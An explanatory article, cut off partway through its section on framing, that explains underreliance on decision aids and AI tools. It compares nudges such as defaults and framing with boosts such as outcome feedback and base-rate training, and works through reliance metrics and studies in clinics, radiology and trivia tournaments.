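# Nudges and boosts as ways to correct underreliance on decision aids

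## What are underreliance, nudges and boosts?

A decision aid is a tool, such as a statistical model or an AI system, that advises a person who makes the final decision. People often use an accurate aid less than its track record justifies, which is called underreliance. Behavioral science offers two main remedies, nudges and boosts. Nudges change how the choice is presented, for example by making the aid's answer the default, which the user must act to change. Boosts improve the user's ability to judge when to follow the aid's advice. Both ideas developed in public policy, in areas such as pensions, diets and medical tests, and researchers now apply them to AI tools as well.

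Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, encountered underreliance in 2024. Its clinicians could click a button in a patient's electronic record to get written feedback on the visit from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Penda's quality team drew 100 cases at random and compared the record before the feedback, the feedback itself, and the record afterwards. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the team gave 85 of the responses one of the top two marks on a five-point scale and judged none of them unsafe. Yet in many cases the clinician did not act on correct, usable feedback, and clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits. Penda's own staff gave the marks, so this was not an independent evaluation, but the results suggest that good advice went unused.

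### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on the aid's advice. Trust is an attitude toward the aid, and a person can have either without the other. When Penda tested a later version of its tool, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient before the advice arrived, and they found it awkward to take those steps back. A clinician in that position may think well of the tool and still not use its advice.

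Experiments on reliance usually follow what psychologists call the judge-advisor framework. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces it to research on human advice, where a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with what the advisor said. In a common version the person answers alone, sees the aid's answer, and then gives a final one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which the two disagree, and one of them is right, into four outcomes:

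| | Person switches to the aid's answer | Person keeps own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right, person wrong | Correct reliance on the aid | Underreliance |
| Aid wrong, person right | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Where the first answer and the advice agree, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on anything.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the same case-by-case meaning, in which people underrely when they reject correct advice and overrely when they accept incorrect advice. But people don't know if advice is correct when they decide whether to follow it, so a sensible person will sometimes reject correct advice. It is fairer to judge the pattern over many cases. Underreliance then means rejecting or discounting advice more than its accuracy warrants, and overreliance means following it more than its accuracy warrants.

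In a hypothetical case, a person and a decision aid disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the aid is right on 80 of them. The person's acceptance rate, meaning the share of disagreements in which they adopt the aid's answer, is 50%, and they choose those cases more or less at random. The person gets 50 answers right: 40 from accepting good advice and 10 from rejecting bad advice. Accepting all the advice would give 80 right answers, and accepting only the good advice would give 100. Selective reliance is the skill of accepting advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. An intervention that only raises the acceptance rate to 100% gains 30 right answers but removes any chance of catching the aid's 20 mistakes.

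### How a nudge works

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave "nudge" its present meaning in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) quote their definition in *Nudging and Boosting*. A nudge is any aspect of the "choice architecture", the setting in which a person chooses, that predictably alters behavior without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes an option.

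Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, point out that nudges work through features of a choice that wouldn't matter to a perfectly rational person but do influence real people, such as the order of a list or the option that takes effect if one does nothing. Save More Tomorrow, a savings program Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi, uses two human tendencies and doesn't require employees to learn about compound interest. People find it harder to give up money today than to promise money from a future pay raise, so the program asks them to commit now to contributions that rise with later raises. Once enrolled, most do nothing and so stay in the program.

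Nudging is based on a picture of the mind as two systems, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. The fast system makes predictable errors, and the slow one is often too sluggish to correct them. If the errors are also hard to train away, it makes sense to arrange the setting so that they push people toward a good result. Applied to a decision aid, the argument would be that people will go on discounting statistical advice whatever anyone teaches them, so a designer does better to make the advice the default, which people follow unless they choose otherwise.

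### How a boost works

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff define boosts as interventions that target competences rather than immediate behavior. These competences may be narrow, such as a bookkeeping routine, or broad, such as the ability to read statistics. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2024), a more recent review, keeps the core of this definition, describing boosts as improving people's competence to make informed choices that fit their own goals, preferences and desires. People must know what a boost is for and be free to turn it down, and it cannot work unless they pay attention.

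One of their favorite examples concerns small business owners who mixed household money with business money. In a field experiment, Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014) taught some of them to keep the money in two drawers and move cash between them only with a written IOU. At the end of the month, the contents of the business drawer show the profit. Owners who learned rules of thumb like this improved their financial practices more than owners who took standard accounting training. So a boost doesn't have to be a long course or teach theory, but Herzog and Hertwig say it is unlikely to work unless people are both able and willing to learn.

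Supporters of boosting reject the pessimistic half of the two-systems account. They argue that the classic experiments on human error gave people written puzzles, little feedback and no practice, whereas experiments of the 1950s and 1960s that let people practice and see results found much better statistical judgment. Their opponents reply that experts in business, medicine and politics still fall for the same illusions after years of practice. Someone who has used a decision aid for a year has also had plenty of practice, but may never have learned which overrides were mistakes, and practice without that feedback does not settle the disagreement.

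### Short-term boosts, long-term boosts and the reversibility test

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish short-term boosts, which help in one setting and usually depend on someone else to supply them, from long-term boosts, which give people a competence they can use at will across situations.

The standard example uses base rates, which people tend to neglect. A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. Herzog and Hertwig describe a clinic where 10% of walk-in patients have had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Certain symptoms appear in 80% of patients with sepsis and in 10% of those without it. How likely is a walk-in patient with these symptoms to have sepsis?

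Many people answer something near 80%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%.

The same calculation is far easier in counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies. Out of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis and 8 of those show the symptoms. Of the other 90, 9 show them too. So 17 patients have the symptoms, and 8 of them have sepsis. A health authority that prints the numbers this way gives its readers a short-term boost. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer (2001) tested a long-term boost. They used a computer tutorial of under two hours to teach people to turn percentages into counts themselves, and performance had not dropped 15 weeks later.

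Neglecting the base rate can lead to underreliance. A clinician who thinks the answer is 80%, and whose decision aid reports 47%, will conclude that the aid underestimates the danger. The clinician then discounts the aid because it handled the base rate correctly. Teaching the clinician to do the count removes that reason for rejecting the advice, but not any others the clinician may have.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose telling nudges and boosts apart in practice by removing the intervention and keeping everything else the same. If behavior returns to what it was before, the intervention was probably a nudge. If the new behavior persists, it was more likely a boost, because people should keep a competence after the intervention ends.

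The test has gaps, and its inventors admit the largest, which is that a nudge people encounter every day may create a habit that outlasts it. They say such a nudge has turned into a boost, but this seems too generous for decision aids. For a year, a claims clerk's screen might show the aid's answer already filled in. If the designer then empties the field, the clerk may keep typing in whatever the aid suggests. But if the clerk accepts wrong suggestions as readily as right ones, the clerk has not become more competent. The test can also mistake a boost for a nudge, because a short-term boost can improve people's reasoning considerably while it is displayed and still have no lasting effect once the display is removed.

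Studies that measure whether an effect persists therefore also need to measure whether people have become more selective about which advice they accept. Herzog and Hertwig similarly urge researchers to measure the competence itself as well as the behavior. They also concede that very few studies have followed boosts over the long term, so the claim that boosts last is based on a few results, such as the 15-week one.

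### Where the main interventions fall

Five interventions are often suggested for correcting underreliance. The last column lists predictions based on the definitions, not experimental results.

| Intervention | What it looks like with a decision aid | Class | If someone removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The aid's answer takes effect unless the user changes it | Nudge | Acceptance falls back |
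| Framing | "Right in 90% of cases" in place of "wrong in 10%" | Nudge | Acceptance falls back |
| Outcome feedback | The user learns the right answer after deciding | Long-term boost, if the user learns from it | What the user learned stays |
| Track-record display | A summary of how often the aid has been right, ideally beside the user's own record | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
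| Base-rate training | The user practices turning percentages into counts | Long-term boost | The skill stays |

Defaults are easy to classify as nudges because they work even on users who have no opinion about the aid, and they don't teach those users anything.

Framing is harder to classify than it looks in the table. Reijula and Hertwig give the example of food labelled as 90% fat-free or as 10% fat. The two labels are logically equivalent but can lead to quite different purchases. An aid's accuracy can be framed in the same way. Changing percentages into natural frequencies is also a change of wording, but it counts as a boost. New wording is a nudge if it makes the aid look more attractive without helping the user reason about it, and a boost if it lets the user make a calculation they could not manage before.

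Outcome feedback may lead people to accept an aid's advice more often when they learn that it was right, and less often when they learn that it was wrong. People can use this feedback to build a competence, but whether they do so is an empirical question. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff warn that information alone is often not enough, since it can be opaque, overwhelming or misleading.

### The hard case of the track record

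A track-record display can belong to any of three classes, and small choices by the designer decide which.

A screen that reads "accuracy: 86%" gives the user plain information. It removes no option, and it may change nothing, because the user has nothing to compare 86% with. A second designer shows that the user and the aid disagreed on 60 past cases, that the aid was right in 42 of them and the user in 18, and that most of the user's 18 were cases with poor-quality scans. This is a short-term boost, because the user can now see when to defer to the aid and when not to, though that ability may well disappear with the screen. The display resembles what Herzog and Hertwig call a fact box, a compact table that gives the benefits and harms of a medical test in absolute numbers so that people can compare them. A third designer, who wants more people to use the aid, announces that it "caught 42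 errors this quarter" and leaves out the other 18 disagreements. This is a nudge, because the message is true and leaves every option open but is worded to steer users toward the aid.

Telling people only the relative change in a risk can strongly affect their decisions. In 1995 a British drug safety committee warned that a newer contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot, but the absolute risk rose only from about 1 to 2 cases per 7,000 women. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Herzog and Hertwig cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Herzog and Hertwig recommend "minimally manipulative" displays, which give absolute numbers without favoring a particular decision. Saying that a decision aid "cuts your errors in half" is misleading in the same way as "doubles the risk" when the true change is from 2 errors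 in 100 to 1.

AI makes selective presentation easy to automate. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses which pieces of machine-written analysis to show beside an AI system's prediction. It mainly picks supporting points to move people toward the prediction and contrary points to move them away. In a task about guessing incomes, the points it favored for a prediction above $50,000 were that the person worked in a professional specialty, was male and had a private-sector job. The algorithm was meant to steer people toward the AI when relying on it was the better decision and away from it otherwise. It therefore distinguishes between cases better than a default does, but the user has not learned to make that distinction.

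Even an accurate and complete record may fail as a boost. A user who sees that the aid was right in 42 of 60 disagreements may simply defer to it every time. That raises accuracy, but the user has treated the record as a sign of the aid's authority. A record broken down by type of case gives people information to reason with on the next decision, provided that they look at the breakdown.

### Mixed forms

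Sunstein (2016) separates "educative" nudges, such as warnings, reminders and nutrition labels, from the kind that rely on inertia. He has written that "some of the best nudges are boosts". Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept much of this and say that educative nudges and short-term boosts largely overlap, since both repair one problem in one place and both need a little effort from the person. Their remaining objection concerns ambition. A label helps only where somebody has put a label, while a person who can read risk figures can do so anywhere, including where companies design the choice for their own benefit. (Whether the distinction also carries moral weight is a separate dispute.)

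The second version of Penda's tool, from January 2025, is an educative nudge against underreliance, though its makers do not call it one. Clinicians no longer had to ask for advice, because the tool checked each stage of the visit in the background and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Yellow was a bell that the clinician could ignore. Red was a pop-up with a reason and a suggested action. The clinician had to read and acknowledge it before going on, but could still refuse the suggestion. In a study of 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of visits that drew a red signal at the first check fell from 45% to 35% over the study, which they interpreted as clinicians learning to avoid the mistakes in advance. If so, the nudge also had a boosting effect. But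 nobody tested whether the improvement would last without the tool, and Penda was also actively encouraging clinicians to use it, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the alerts alone.

Educative nudges can also be used to correct overreliance. *Safety Nudges* (2026) reports a two-week field trial of prompts for people using AI chatbots in their daily lives. Such a prompt might draw attention to an unusually confident answer or to a chatbot that is being too agreeable. These prompts are meant to encourage more scrutiny, so a user who already doubts the chatbot too much would need a different one.

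Reijula and Hertwig propose self-nudging, which means teaching people how nudges work so that they can rearrange their own surroundings, for instance by moving the cookies to the back of the cupboard. People need to see the link between the setting and their behavior, and to know a way to break it. Herzog and Hertwig class this as a boost because it gives people lasting know-how. They cite an app called one sec, which makes users wait a few seconds before opening sites they have chosen to use less; after six weeks, users opened those sites 57% less often. Similarly, a radiologist who knows that she dismisses her software's advice too quickly could set it to ask her for a written reason before each override, and could switch the request off whenever she liked. Self-nudging doesn't fit underreliance perfectly, because it addresses failures of self-control, where people already know what they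 want to do, whereas people who underrely often don't see a problem.

A "nudge plus" is still designed by someone other than the user, but it also prompts the user to reflect. In *Nudge plus*, Banerjee and John (2021) define it as a nudge with an active trigger for reflection. The nudge and the trigger may be one device or two, and the reflection may come before, after or at the same time as the nudge. A two-part example is a default meal preceded by a pledge to eat sustainably. Their one-part example is a decision aid, the satellite navigator in a car, which suggests a route that drivers can ignore without penalty. Drivers who remember its past mistakes consciously decide when to follow it, and Banerjee and John suggest building on that reflection to turn the device into a full nudge plus. For a medical or financial aid, the equivalent might be a filled-in answer followed by a question about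 what information the user has that the aid lacks.

Banerjee and John said nudge plus differs from boosting because a boost can give people a quick rule without making them reflect. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet shown nudge plus to be more effective than an ordinary nudge. Herzog and Hertwig describe a later experiment, from 2023, in which Banerjee and colleagues used an imaginary food delivery service to compare ordinary nudges with versions that added reflection. Asking people to pledge a more sustainable diet, and then setting the greenest order as the default, had the largest effect on what they intended to choose, though the experiment did not measure real orders.

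## How can one tell that people rely too little, and why do they?

To tell whether people rely too little on a decision aid, a researcher has to know what each person thought before seeing the advice, what the advice was, what the person finally decided, and which answer was right. Counting how often a clinic's staff follow the aid isn't enough, because a doctor who keeps her own answer may have good reason to.

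### Answering twice

Most experiments collect this information with the judge-advisor design, in which people answer before and after seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments, 20 of which used this design. A few showed the advice together with the question, which is closer to how many real tools work, but then researchers can't see whether people changed their minds.

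Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice might make them stubborn, and so create some of the underreliance it is meant to measure. Fogliato and colleagues looked into this with people who predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's recommendation along with the question, and the other saw it only after answering. The groups' accuracy did not clearly differ. However, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the best achievable score differed between the groups, so the comparison may need re-examining.

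A larger limitation is that the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices. Seven experiments also used a simulated AI. Results from such studies may not carry over to a radiologist using a real tool.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a homeowner guesses that a repair will cost $400, gets advice that it will cost $600, and settles on $460. The homeowner moved $60 of the $200 toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 60/200, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

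*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 37% of the way toward advice when the description of the adviser was neutral, 32% when it suggested poor advice, and 48% when it suggested good advice.

Whether 37% is too little depends on how accurate the advice is. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

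(variance of the person's errors) / (variance of the person's errors + variance of the aid's errors).

The right weight on the aid's advice is 0.5 if the aid is as accurate as the person, and two thirds if its error variance is half the person's. A weight of 0.3 would be right only if the aid's error variance were about 2.3 times the person's.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, designed an experiment in which they could calculate the ideal use of advice. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers whose average accuracy was about the same as the participants' own. The ideal average weight on advice was therefore about 0.5, but participants in the first experiment gave it 0.36. One adviser was much more accurate than the participants. Its advice raised their accuracy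 by 16 percentage points, but they were still 6 points less accurate than the adviser, so they would have done better to copy it every time.

The same average weight on advice can come from very different behavior. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* notes that people often don't adjust at all, sometimes move part of the way toward the advice and sometimes adopt it completely. An average of 0.37 could mean that everyone moves 37% of the way, or that 37% of people adopt the advice and the rest ignore it.

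### Two measures for right and wrong answers

Many decisions have no halfway point, since a bone is either broken or not. For these, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, write them as fractions:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the aid right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
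- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was first right and the aid wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone who always follows the aid's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Underreliance usually appears as low relative AI reliance combined with high relative self-reliance.

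Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, bring together seven sets of data in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and decided again. Their counts give the following figures:

| Task | AI | Switched to right advice | Kept right answer | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | Simulated | 16% | 91% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
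| Heart tracings | Simulated | 41% | 86% | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | Simulated | 37% | 85% | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions | Simulated | 34% | 85% | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 34% | 78% | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 81% | 90% | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 64% | 77% | 73% | 80% |

With the knee scans, the AI was right 284 times when the radiologists were wrong, but they switched to its answer only 46 of those times. Bad advice rarely misled them, but they also rejected most of the good advice and ended up less accurate than the AI alone.

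In four of the seven tasks, the AI alone beat the clinicians who used it. In all four, clinicians kept a wrong answer despite good advice more often than they kept a right answer despite bad advice, which suggests that they deferred too little. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, instead call the result a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

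The two real AI systems got clinicians to switch much more often. Doctors may take a real tool more seriously, but the tasks and the doctors also differed, and the spinal figure is based on only 47 cases.

### A worked example

A low switching rate does not prove underreliance on its own, because the person is sometimes right when the two disagree. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, while the aid gets 80 right and its errors are independent of the person's. Both are right on 56 questions (0.7 × 0.8 = 56%) and both are wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 38, where the aid is right on 24 and the person on 14.

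If the person accepts a share *r* of the aid's answers in those 38 cases without regard to which are good, the number of right answers is

56 + 24*r* + 14(1 − *r*) = 70 + 10*r*.

Each increase in acceptance raises the number of right answers, up to 80 when the person always follows the aid. A person who can partly tell good advice from bad can do better. If they accept 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, they get 56 + 19.2 + 8.4 = 83.6% right.

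| How the person treats disagreements | Acceptance rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 0% | 70% |
| Accepts half the advice at random | 50% | 75% |
| Accepts 65% at random | 65% | 76.5% |
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 80% |
| Accepts 80% of right and 40% of wrong advice | 65% | 83.6% |
| Accepts all right and no wrong advice | 63% | 94% |

Three of these people accept roughly the same share of advice, but their accuracy ranges from 76.5% to 94%, so one can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether someone relies too little. The person who accepts 65% at random should accept everything, because the aid is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements and they can't pick out the other 14, whereas the person with perfect judgment should keep their current acceptance rate.

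The gain from being selective also depends on the person's and the aid's errors being independent. Suppose instead that the two tend to fail on the same cases, so that of 100 cases both are right in 65, only the aid in 15, only the person in 5 and neither in 15. The formula 70 + 10*r* still holds, but accepting 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice now gives 80% accuracy, the same as always following the aid.

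### Too little reliance, or the wrong advice accepted

Guo and colleagues base a method on this distinction. They compare a person's acceptance rate, which they call the "reliance level", with that of an ideal decision-maker who knows how accurate the person and the aid are and draws the right conclusions from each case. A person who accepts advice less often than the ideal decision-maker underrelies, even if some of the advice they rejected was wrong.

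They then split the person's lost accuracy into two parts. Reliance loss comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall. It is the ideal score minus the best score possible at the person's acceptance rate. Discrimination loss comes from accepting the wrong pieces of advice, and is the difference between that best possible score and the person's actual score.

If a perfect reader of the cases could always tell who was right, the ideal score for the selective person in the example would be 94%. That person accepts 24.8 answers on average. An ideal judge who had to accept the same number would accept all 24 right ones and hardly any wrong ones, and would score 93.2%. The selective person's reliance loss is therefore 0.8 points, and the discrimination loss is 9.6. For the person who accepts half the advice at random, if nothing in the cases reveals which advice is good, the ideal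 score is only 80% and the whole shortfall of 5 points is reliance loss.

A nudge that only raises acceptance suits the second person but would harm the first, who would fall from 83.6% to 80% by accepting everything and needs a boost in judgment instead.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The participants accepted advice somewhat more often than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance on the AI's explanations. But this excess hurt the participants' performance only slightly, while accepting the wrong advice hurt it far more. In practice, the method's ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written texts. Estimating it from the same data can produce a score better than anyone could achieve.

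### When rejecting advice is justified

Campagner and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for cases in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's error. In Meehl's illustration, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, however good its record, because it doesn't take the injury into account.

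The more accurate the aid, the stronger such information has to be to justify overruling it. In the 70/80 example, the aid is right in 24 disagreements for every 14 in which the person is right, or odds of about 1.7 to 1. A new fact justifies rejecting the advice if it is more than 1.7 times as likely to turn up when the aid is wrong as when it is right. For an aid that is right 90% of the time, the odds in a disagreement are 27 to 7, so the fact has to be nearly 4 times as likely. A broken leg would be strong enough evidence in either case.

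The fact must also be one the aid has not already used. If a doctor overrules a recommendation because the patient is old, but the aid already took age into account, she counts age twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this mistake called correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they know even though the two share some evidence. In the paper's mathematical model, a weak AI whose evidence overlaps moderately with the user's can make the user's decisions worse. The same AI would help if it drew mostly on evidence the user lacked.

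Experts sometimes reject advice for good reasons. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. In 86 instances, five or more of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. Most of the AI's errors were fractures it missed. A low acceptance rate in those cases would have reflected skill. However, a single radiologist does not know whether four colleagues would agree with her, so the figure doesn't justify every individual override.

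### How common is underreliance now?

In experiments described by He and colleagues, Logg and colleagues found that algorithmic advice influenced people more than human advice did, which they called "algorithm appreciation". People therefore do not generally prefer human advice to a machine's. But they can still rely too little on algorithms. For example, someone might give a person's advice a weight of 0.3 and an algorithm's 0.4 when both deserve 0.5. Logg and colleagues also found that experts may discount algorithmic advice more than laypeople do, which matters because many decision aids are built for experts.

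Agarwal and colleagues found, as Amin and colleagues report, that AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances because the radiologists combined the predictions with their own information imperfectly. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), which Agarwal coauthored, analyzed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists gave each disease a probability from 0 to 100. The half who gained more from AI reduced their average error by about 0.5 points, while the other half increased theirs by about 0.4. Years of experience, specialist training and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used any of these to pick out the radiologists who needed help with the tool.

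The newest studies conflict on whether people rely on aids too much or too little. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* compared doctors in Singapore at three levels of seniority. When a doctor's reading differed from the AI's, the AI was right about 55% of the time for consultants, 63% for senior residents and 67% for junior residents. Yet no group agreed with the AI significantly more after seeing its answers. The junior residents had the most to gain from deferring to the AI, so their small change is the clearest sign of underreliance in the study.

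Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found much less underreliance. They ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. Teams gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then agreed on a final answer. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases where they had started out right. Their accuracy rose from 43% to 82%. However, when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed chances rose to 64.5%. People who consult several chatbots might face that situation, though users of a single aid don't.

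*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result in court work. It tested an AI assistant for people who check court rulings made when a defendant fails to respond. The reviewers accepted most of the correct recommendations and caught most of the AI's mistakes.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that overreliance was the main problem. The AI was right on only 46 of 122 low-confidence items, and participants who saw its answers adopted the incorrect ones more than half the time.

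This evidence can't give a single rate of underreliance, because the studies use different tasks and aids and researchers look for overreliance more often. Of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. But underreliance clearly still occurs. It seems most likely among trained people who have already formed a view, while people who can't answer a question themselves may follow the aid too readily.

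### Why people reject good advice

One reason people rely too little on aids is **inertia**. Changing an answer takes effort, and many people keep the one they have. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes a related mechanism, anchoring, in which people start from their own estimate and adjust it too little. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also discount advice that they receive before they see the task, when they don't yet have an answer of their own. The obvious remedy is to make the aid's answer the default, though this favors the aid's answer equally whether or not it is right.

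**Overconfidence.** People who overestimated their own performance relied less on an AI system in a study by He and colleagues. But people can discount advice without believing they are better than the adviser. Participants in a study by Zonca and colleagues thought they were right 55% of the time, when the true figure was 46%. They overestimated the advisers' accuracy by about as much, yet still favored their own answers. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how accurate they and each adviser really were, but the average weight of advice was 0.35, almost the same as before. A track-record display gives people this kind of information, so it may achieve little unless they also learn how to act on it.

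People also know the reasons for their own answer but often not the aid's, which can make their own seem better supported. Explanations might help. In the trivia tournaments, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question, but Gor and colleagues did not assign the explanations at random, so they cannot rule out other causes.

**Intolerance of machine error.** In one trivia tournament, an AI teammate interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Seeing a longer track record would put one absurd error in proportion, and framing could direct attention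 to the aid's successes. But losing patience is not always a mistake, since eight of the nine trivia teams scored more points by muting AI teammates than they would have by leaving them active.

**Misread probabilities.** Some people neglect the base rate, as in the earlier sepsis example, which training could correct. Zonca and colleagues found that participants also gave too much weight to advisers who were confident in general and too little to an adviser's confidence about the case at hand. Sometimes the scores themselves are uninformative. When the trivia players and the AI systems disagreed, the systems' confidence scores were almost useless for picking the right answer. Training users to read such scores wouldn't help, so the designer has to fix them.

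Some people **want control over the decision**, even if they accept that the aid is usually right. Teaching them more statistics would not address this desire. He and colleagues cite later work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people became more willing to use an imperfect algorithm once they could modify its advice. A default that is easy to edit may therefore suit these users better than one they can only accept or reject. Self-nudging might also suit them, because they would choose the prompt themselves.

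**Fear of blame.** Workers may underrely on a decision aid because they worry about what others will conclude from their decision. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models employees who make forecasts using their own information and an algorithm's. Less skilled employees would do best to follow the algorithm, but following it suggests that they have nothing to add. They sometimes override it to protect their reputation, even though they know this makes the forecast worse. The model is theoretical and concerns reputation more than blame for a particular error, but it shows how a fully rational person could underrely.

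These employees already know that the algorithm forecasts better than they do, so improving their judgment would not help. A default might help, because accepting the algorithm's answer would reveal less about any one person's ability if everyone started from it. The more direct remedy is for the employer to stop treating an override as a sign of skill. That would change the employee's incentives, so it is neither a nudge nor a boost.

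## How far do defaults and framing raise the use of a good aid?

A designer can make the aid's answer the default, describe the aid's accuracy more favorably, or show the advice before the user has formed a view. Any of these may raise acceptance, but users' decisions become more accurate only if the extra advice they accept is mostly right.

### How a default works

*Partitioning default effects* (2011) gives three reasons people stay with a default: changing it takes effort, people may read it as an endorsement, and they use it as the reference point for judging the alternatives. Its three experiments showed that the reference point can play a major role.

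A radiology program might open each report with the aid's finding already typed in, so that a doctor who disagrees has to delete it. A weaker default is opt-out use, in which the aid checks every case unless the doctor turns it off. Opt-out use gets more doctors to see the advice, but they can still ignore it. A program can also ask for a written reason before each override. This works mainly by making overrides take more effort, and it is a nudge only if it adds little effort, so a one-line reason probably qualifies but a two-page form doesn't.

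Some experiments make a person's first answer the default. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's advice and then the question again, with each person's first answer already filled in. Anyone who did nothing kept that answer, so some of the underreliance in experiments like this may come from the screen's design.

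*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision aid's advice as a reference point, assuming that a mistake hurts more if the person made it against that advice. In a simplified version, suppose an ordinary mistake carries a loss of 1, a mistake against advice carries a loss of 2, and the person thinks the aid is right with probability *p*. The expected loss is 1 − *p* from following the advice and 2*p* from overriding it. The person therefore follows the advice whenever *p* is above one third, whereas someone who minded both mistakes equally would follow it only above one half. The extra loss offsets some underreliance, but it also makes people accept advice they think is probably wrong.

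In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested one part of a default, the effort of overriding it, with 2,784 people. Participants checked carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Requiring them to correct any error they flagged made them override the AI less, as a designer worried about underreliance might want, but it also made them more likely to accept wrong figures. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect.

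According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a nudge's effect also depends on whether the person already wanted the nudged option. The review also finds that people respond to nudges whether they are deciding automatically or deliberately, which weakens the two-systems argument for nudging. If prior preference matters in the same way for decision aids, a filled-in answer will move a user with no firm opinion more than a doctor who has already settled on a different diagnosis, even though the doctor is more likely to underrely on the aid.

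### Framing the aid's accuracy

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a 1982 study by McNeil and colleagues in which people were far more likely to consent to a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate instead of its mortality rate. Describing an aid by its successes instead of its errors might likewise increase its use. However, the effect could fade quickly, because the user of an aid keeps seeing its mistakes, while a patient usually makes such a choice once.

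Other changes in presentation can affect how people treat right and wrong advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual pattern puzzles with an AI's help. Some also saw a written explanation of the AI's answer, and others saw the probability the AI assigned to that answer.

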